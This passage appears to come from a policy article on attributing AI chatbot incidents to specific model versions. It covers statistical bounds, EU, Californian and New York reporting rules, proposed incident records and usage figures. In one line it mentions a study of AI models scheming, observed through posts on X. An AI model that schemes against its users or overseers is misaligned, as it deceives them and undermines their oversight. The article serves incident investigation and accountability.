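Records often show which broad generation of model was involved in an incident, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5, even when the exact version is unknown. Dates can also rule out models that hadn't been released yet. A ChatGPT incident from June 2025 can't have involved GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August.

Grouping models broadly reduces the number of wrong labels, but models in the same group can differ widely in capability. GPT-5.5, for example, spans 18 points on Epoch AI's index.

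There are also few model generations to compare. If three generations have different incident rates and capability has no effect, the rates will still rise in order of capability one time in six. With five generations the chance falls to 1 in 120, but the oldest would come from a time when people used chatbots very differently. A chatbot without tools, for example, can't delete a production database. Comparing generations can therefore reveal new kinds of failure, but some of these result from giving models more access rather than from their greater capability.

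### Computing bounds

When some incidents have no model label, an analyst can also calculate the lowest and highest possible share that involved a particular model. Suppose there are 100 incidents, each involving either a new model or an old one. Records identify the new model in 15 and the old model in 25, and the other 60 have no label. The new model's share is 15% if all 60 involved the old model, and 75% if they all involved the new one.

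If the existing labels are correct, the true share is between 15% and 75%. Discarding the unlabelled incidents would give a single figure, 15/40 or 37.5%, but that figure is right only if the unlabelled incidents have the same mix of models as the labelled ones.

The bounds are always as wide as the unlabelled share, which is 60 percentage points here. Only two of the 14 ChatGPT records described earlier include a model name, so their bounds would be about 86 points wide.

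Further evidence can narrow them:

- If 20 of the 60 unlabelled incidents happened before the new model's release, they must involve the old one. The upper bound falls to 55%.
- The analyst could then investigate a random 20 of the remaining 40. If 8 involved the new model, its share of all 100 incidents would probably be between 25% and 38%, with 95% confidence.

The second step works only if investigators can identify the model in nearly every sampled case. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest verifying incident reports with the people who posted them, and the same message could ask which model they were using.

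Even if we knew the exact share of incidents each model caused, we would also need to know how much people used each one to tell which fails more often. If the new model caused 40% of incidents, it could be safer or more dangerous than the old one, depending on usage. For this example, the table shows the ratio of the new model's incident rate to the old model's.

| New model's share of conversations | If it caused 15% of incidents | If it caused 40% | If it caused 75% |
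|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 6.0 | 27 |
| 40% | 0.26 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

For example, if the new model caused 40% of incidents and handled 40% of conversations, the two models would have the same incident rate. If it caused the same share of incidents but handled 10% of conversations, its rate would be six times the old model's.

Wide bounds on the new model's share of incidents can still show which model had the higher rate if one model handled a large enough share of conversations. If the new model handled less than 15% of conversations, it had the higher rate of recorded incidents anywhere within the bounds. If it handled more than 75%, it had the lower rate. Between those figures, either model could have had the higher rate.

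These bounds don't cover incidents that were never recorded. *Scheming in the wild* also lacks usage figures. The paper acknowledges that estimating how readily models scheme would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't, which posts on X can't provide.

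## What would reports need to contain for incidents to be tied to versions?

To tie an incident to a version, a report would need the exact time of the harmful reply and the provider's own identifiers for the weights, system prompt, settings and tools that produced it. Four sets of rules now cover AI incident reports, two in the EU, one in California and one in New York, and none clearly requires all of these details. None requires figures on how much people used each version, so researchers could not calculate a failure rate even from a complete set of reports.

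### What the rules require

| Rules | Who receives the report | Fields that identify the system | First report due | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (draft form) | National market surveillance authority | Database ID; name; model; catalogue, serial and batch numbers; software and firmware versions | 2 to 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The model involved, which can mean a particular version | 2 to 15 days | Underlying duties since August 2025 |
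| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | None | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | From January 2027 |

The most detailed fields are in the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. They suit a device better than a chatbot, because a serial number can identify one faulty machine, while millions of people reach a chatbot through the same service. A model version would naturally go under "Software version", but the form has no instruction to put it there, and a company could enter the version of its phone app instead. The form also has no field for the system prompt, settings or routing.

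It also records dates without times, even in the field labelled "Date and time of detection". OpenAI changed the system prompt for HH late at night on 27 April 2025, so a date alone could not show which prompt a user had that day. Sidhu and colleagues add that the Commission does not define an incident's end date, which could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Only the day of the fix would help to date a faulty version.

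The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the form's starting date. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Because the form applies only to high-risk systems, companies will probably not have to file it before those dates.

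The European Commission's draft guidance on the form (2025) leaves general-purpose models to a separate reporting duty, which is more relevant to ChatGPT. That duty requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to comply. The Commission published a matching form on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

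Companies that sign the code agree to report the incident's start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, and their response. The glossary defines "model" as the relevant version or versions "as the context requires", and versions can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safety measures. Naming the version therefore comes close to giving a full configuration. But because the definition depends on context, a company might claim that "GPT-4o" is precise enough.

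The code also requires a root cause analysis that covers the inputs behind the harmful output, which should include the system prompt. However, the analysis is not due until the final report, up to 60 days after the company resolves the incident. Companies can also combine similar incidents in one report, which could mix several versions. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says one would expect the Commission's form to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, a reader could mistake a first guess about the version for a settled finding.

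California and New York require the same four items in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. Counsel Stack reproduces California's list, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's. A developer could name the version in the description, but neither list requires even the model's name.

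Both laws cover only "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The deaths behind the lawsuits over GPT-4o would probably not qualify. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new office can add reporting requirements, so it could introduce a field for the model version without a new law.

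The public will see little of what companies report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential portal for reports from developers and the public. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the state legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York exempts incident reports from public disclosure, and its yearly report, which starts in 2028, will contain anonymised totals. Under the EU code, the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the AI Office.

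The two states' rules on new models may help more with version attribution than their rules on incidents. When a developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report that includes the release date. This should produce a public, dated record of the largest changes. But Morrison Foerster explains that large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update, HH, to be fairly subtle, so it might not have published a report on it.

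### What researchers have proposed

Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include the exact versions of the model and the system around it. They also ask for the version of each tool an agent used, and for links to archived copies of the public documentation from the time. An investigator who read only today's documentation could assume the product already had a feature that was added later.

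They recommend that developers keep a change log for each new model version, listing the training data, feedback and learning methods behind the update and any changes to the scaffolding. Such a log for HH would have recorded the additional reward signal that OpenAI's public notes omitted.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, the email flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as their case study. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public advisories did not explain how Copilot's defences had failed. They write that investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning, and change logs for the defences and the patch. With these, investigators could judge whether the patch had removed the cause or only blocked one attack. The secure access that Ezell and colleagues propose for serious incidents could be at the company's offices or through a special API.

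According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's common reporting framework focuses more on how people were using the system. It covers the system's autonomy, whether several systems interacted, and whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. These details help explain an incident once the version is known. The framework may also influence European forms, because the Commission seeks to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's.

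Sidhu and colleagues propose their own form, which requires the model name and version. An optional field describes the deployment, including its connections to other tools. Users and third parties can submit the form, as well as companies, but a bereaved parent would rarely know the version. People can mark dates as "known", "estimated" or "unknown", but the version field doesn't offer these options. Adding them would be a simple improvement and would discourage guessing.

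Under their guidelines for companies, a provider would record version identifiers and configuration settings while the system runs. It would also keep a time-stamped history of model updates, fine-tuning, and changes to safety filters and tools, stored so that tampering can be detected. A person reporting an incident could then describe the circumstances, and the provider could use them to look up the version.

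### A minimal record

Seven items would be enough to attribute most incidents to a version. Suppose a man in Lisbon uses an invented chatbot called Tern, whose maker is in San Francisco. He selects the model Tern 4 and asks whether he can take two medicines together. The first two replies tell him to ask a pharmacist. The third says the combination is safe, and he ends up in hospital.

| Item | Entry for the harmful reply | Who holds it |
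|---|---|---|
| Time and time zone | 00:40 on 3 November 2026, UTC+0 | The provider; the user, if the app shows times |
| Product and access route | Tern, Android app, free account | The user and the provider |
| Model version | Tern 4 Mini, weights M-0918 | The provider |
| System prompt identifier | P-212 | The provider |
| Settings | Memory on; "standard" thinking, level 3 | The user sees the labels; the provider holds the level |
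| Tools | Web search available but not used | The provider; the user may see whether it searched |
| Routing history | Replies 1 and 2 from Tern 4; reply 3 from Tern 4 Mini, after he reached his usage limit; server group E | The provider |

The man would probably report in good faith that Tern 4 had harmed him on 3 November, but the app had switched him to a smaller model. The date could also mislead an investigator. Suppose the company replaced the weights of both models at 18:00 on 2 November in San Francisco, which was 02:00 on 3 November in Lisbon. An investigator who had only the Lisbon date might blame the new weights, although the reply came 80 minutes before the update.

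The record includes the server group to catch faults like Anthropic's misrouting in August 2025. If another company had built Tern on a model it did not own, neither that company nor the model's developer could complete the record alone, because the company would hold the prompt and tool records and the developer would hold the details of the weights.

A company can identify a system prompt without revealing its text by running the text through a hash function, which turns it into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single word almost certainly gives a different one. Investigators could then establish that two incidents involved the same prompt by comparing codes. Before hashing, the company would need to remove details that vary by user or day, such as saved memories or the date, or nearly every conversation would have its own code.

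### How much people used each version

Even with perfect records of this kind, researchers could only count failures. To calculate failure rates, they would also need usage figures, which only the provider has.

The closest item in the rules is the estimated number of users affected, a field in the European Commission's draft form. That number measures the size of one incident but doesn't show how many people used the same version safely.

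A provider could supply the missing figures in a table published regularly, whether or not an incident had occurred. The most useful figure would be the number of conversations each version handled per week, split by product and access route, with the share of users in each experiment. For long-running agents, the table could give hours of activity instead. Separate totals for sensitive subjects such as medicine or self-harm would let researchers compare versions on similar conversations. Providers would have to use software to sort conversations by subject, and sorting errors would carry over into the incident rates.

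### Objections to collecting and disclosing this information

Chat logs can contain some of the most private things people write, so companies have good reason not to hand them over freely. The minimal record avoids much of this privacy problem because it includes none of the conversation's text. But it is still personal information if someone can link it to an account, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from supposedly anonymous data. A public database could therefore publish the version and the date and give the exact time only to investigators. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest including redacted extracts of logs in the incident report and making fuller records available on request.

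Deletion is a harder problem because the logs may be gone before a family sues. The EU code requires signatories to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years, but this requirement covers what they gather for that purpose, and a company can't gather logs it has already deleted. In its text, the European Commission recognises that information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of an incident, and calls for processes to document that information beforehand.

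Providers could delete the text on schedule but keep the version record for longer. An incident report could then combine the text from the user's saved chat with the version from the provider's record. If a customer has an agreement that the provider stores nothing, the provider could return the identifiers with each reply for the customer to keep. Ezell and colleagues also propose keeping full logs for longer in riskier uses, such as agents that help people make financial decisions, though this brings back the privacy problem.

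An investigator who wants to replay a conversation also needs the old weights. Signatories of the EU code must keep documentation, including descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures, for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market. The required documentation does not include the weights, so a company could comply and still be unable to run the version that caused the harm.

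Companies may also object that version details are trade secrets. A code such as M-0918 reveals very little about how a model works, although a long series of codes would show competitors how often a company updates its products. US rules on vehicle crashes offer a precedent for collecting versions while keeping them confidential. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems, and to include the system's version. If a company claimed that the version was confidential business information, the agency left it out of the public data. The agency could still group those crashes by version, but outside researchers could not.

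Usage figures are more commercially sensitive, but researchers don't need exact ones. In the earlier example, the new model handled 30% of conversations and had twice the old model's incident rate. If that share were reported to the nearest 10 percentage points, researchers could still place the ratio of incident rates between about 1.9 and 2.2.

People who report incidents shouldn't have to find the model version, because this adds to their work and, as the FLARE-AI survey found, users often can't see it. Their reports matter because automated monitoring misses a great deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A long technical form could discourage them. It would be easier if every chatbot let users copy a reference code for a reply, as OpenAI already does for conversations, and the provider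 used it to complete the record. Authorities would still have to read more reports if the rules covered less serious incidents.

The last objection is that there is no shared system for naming versions, and that experiments make one impractical. If a company runs 10 experiments at once, each dividing users into two groups, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If the product had 260 incidents, most combinations would have none, so giving each its own name would be almost useless.

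Recording the parts separately avoids this. If each experiment divides users evenly and has no effect on harm, its two groups should have about 130 incidents each, and a large imbalance would be a reason to investigate. Companies can do this without agreeing on a common naming scheme, as long as each provider gives every set of weights and every system prompt its own identifier and never reuses an identifier after a change.
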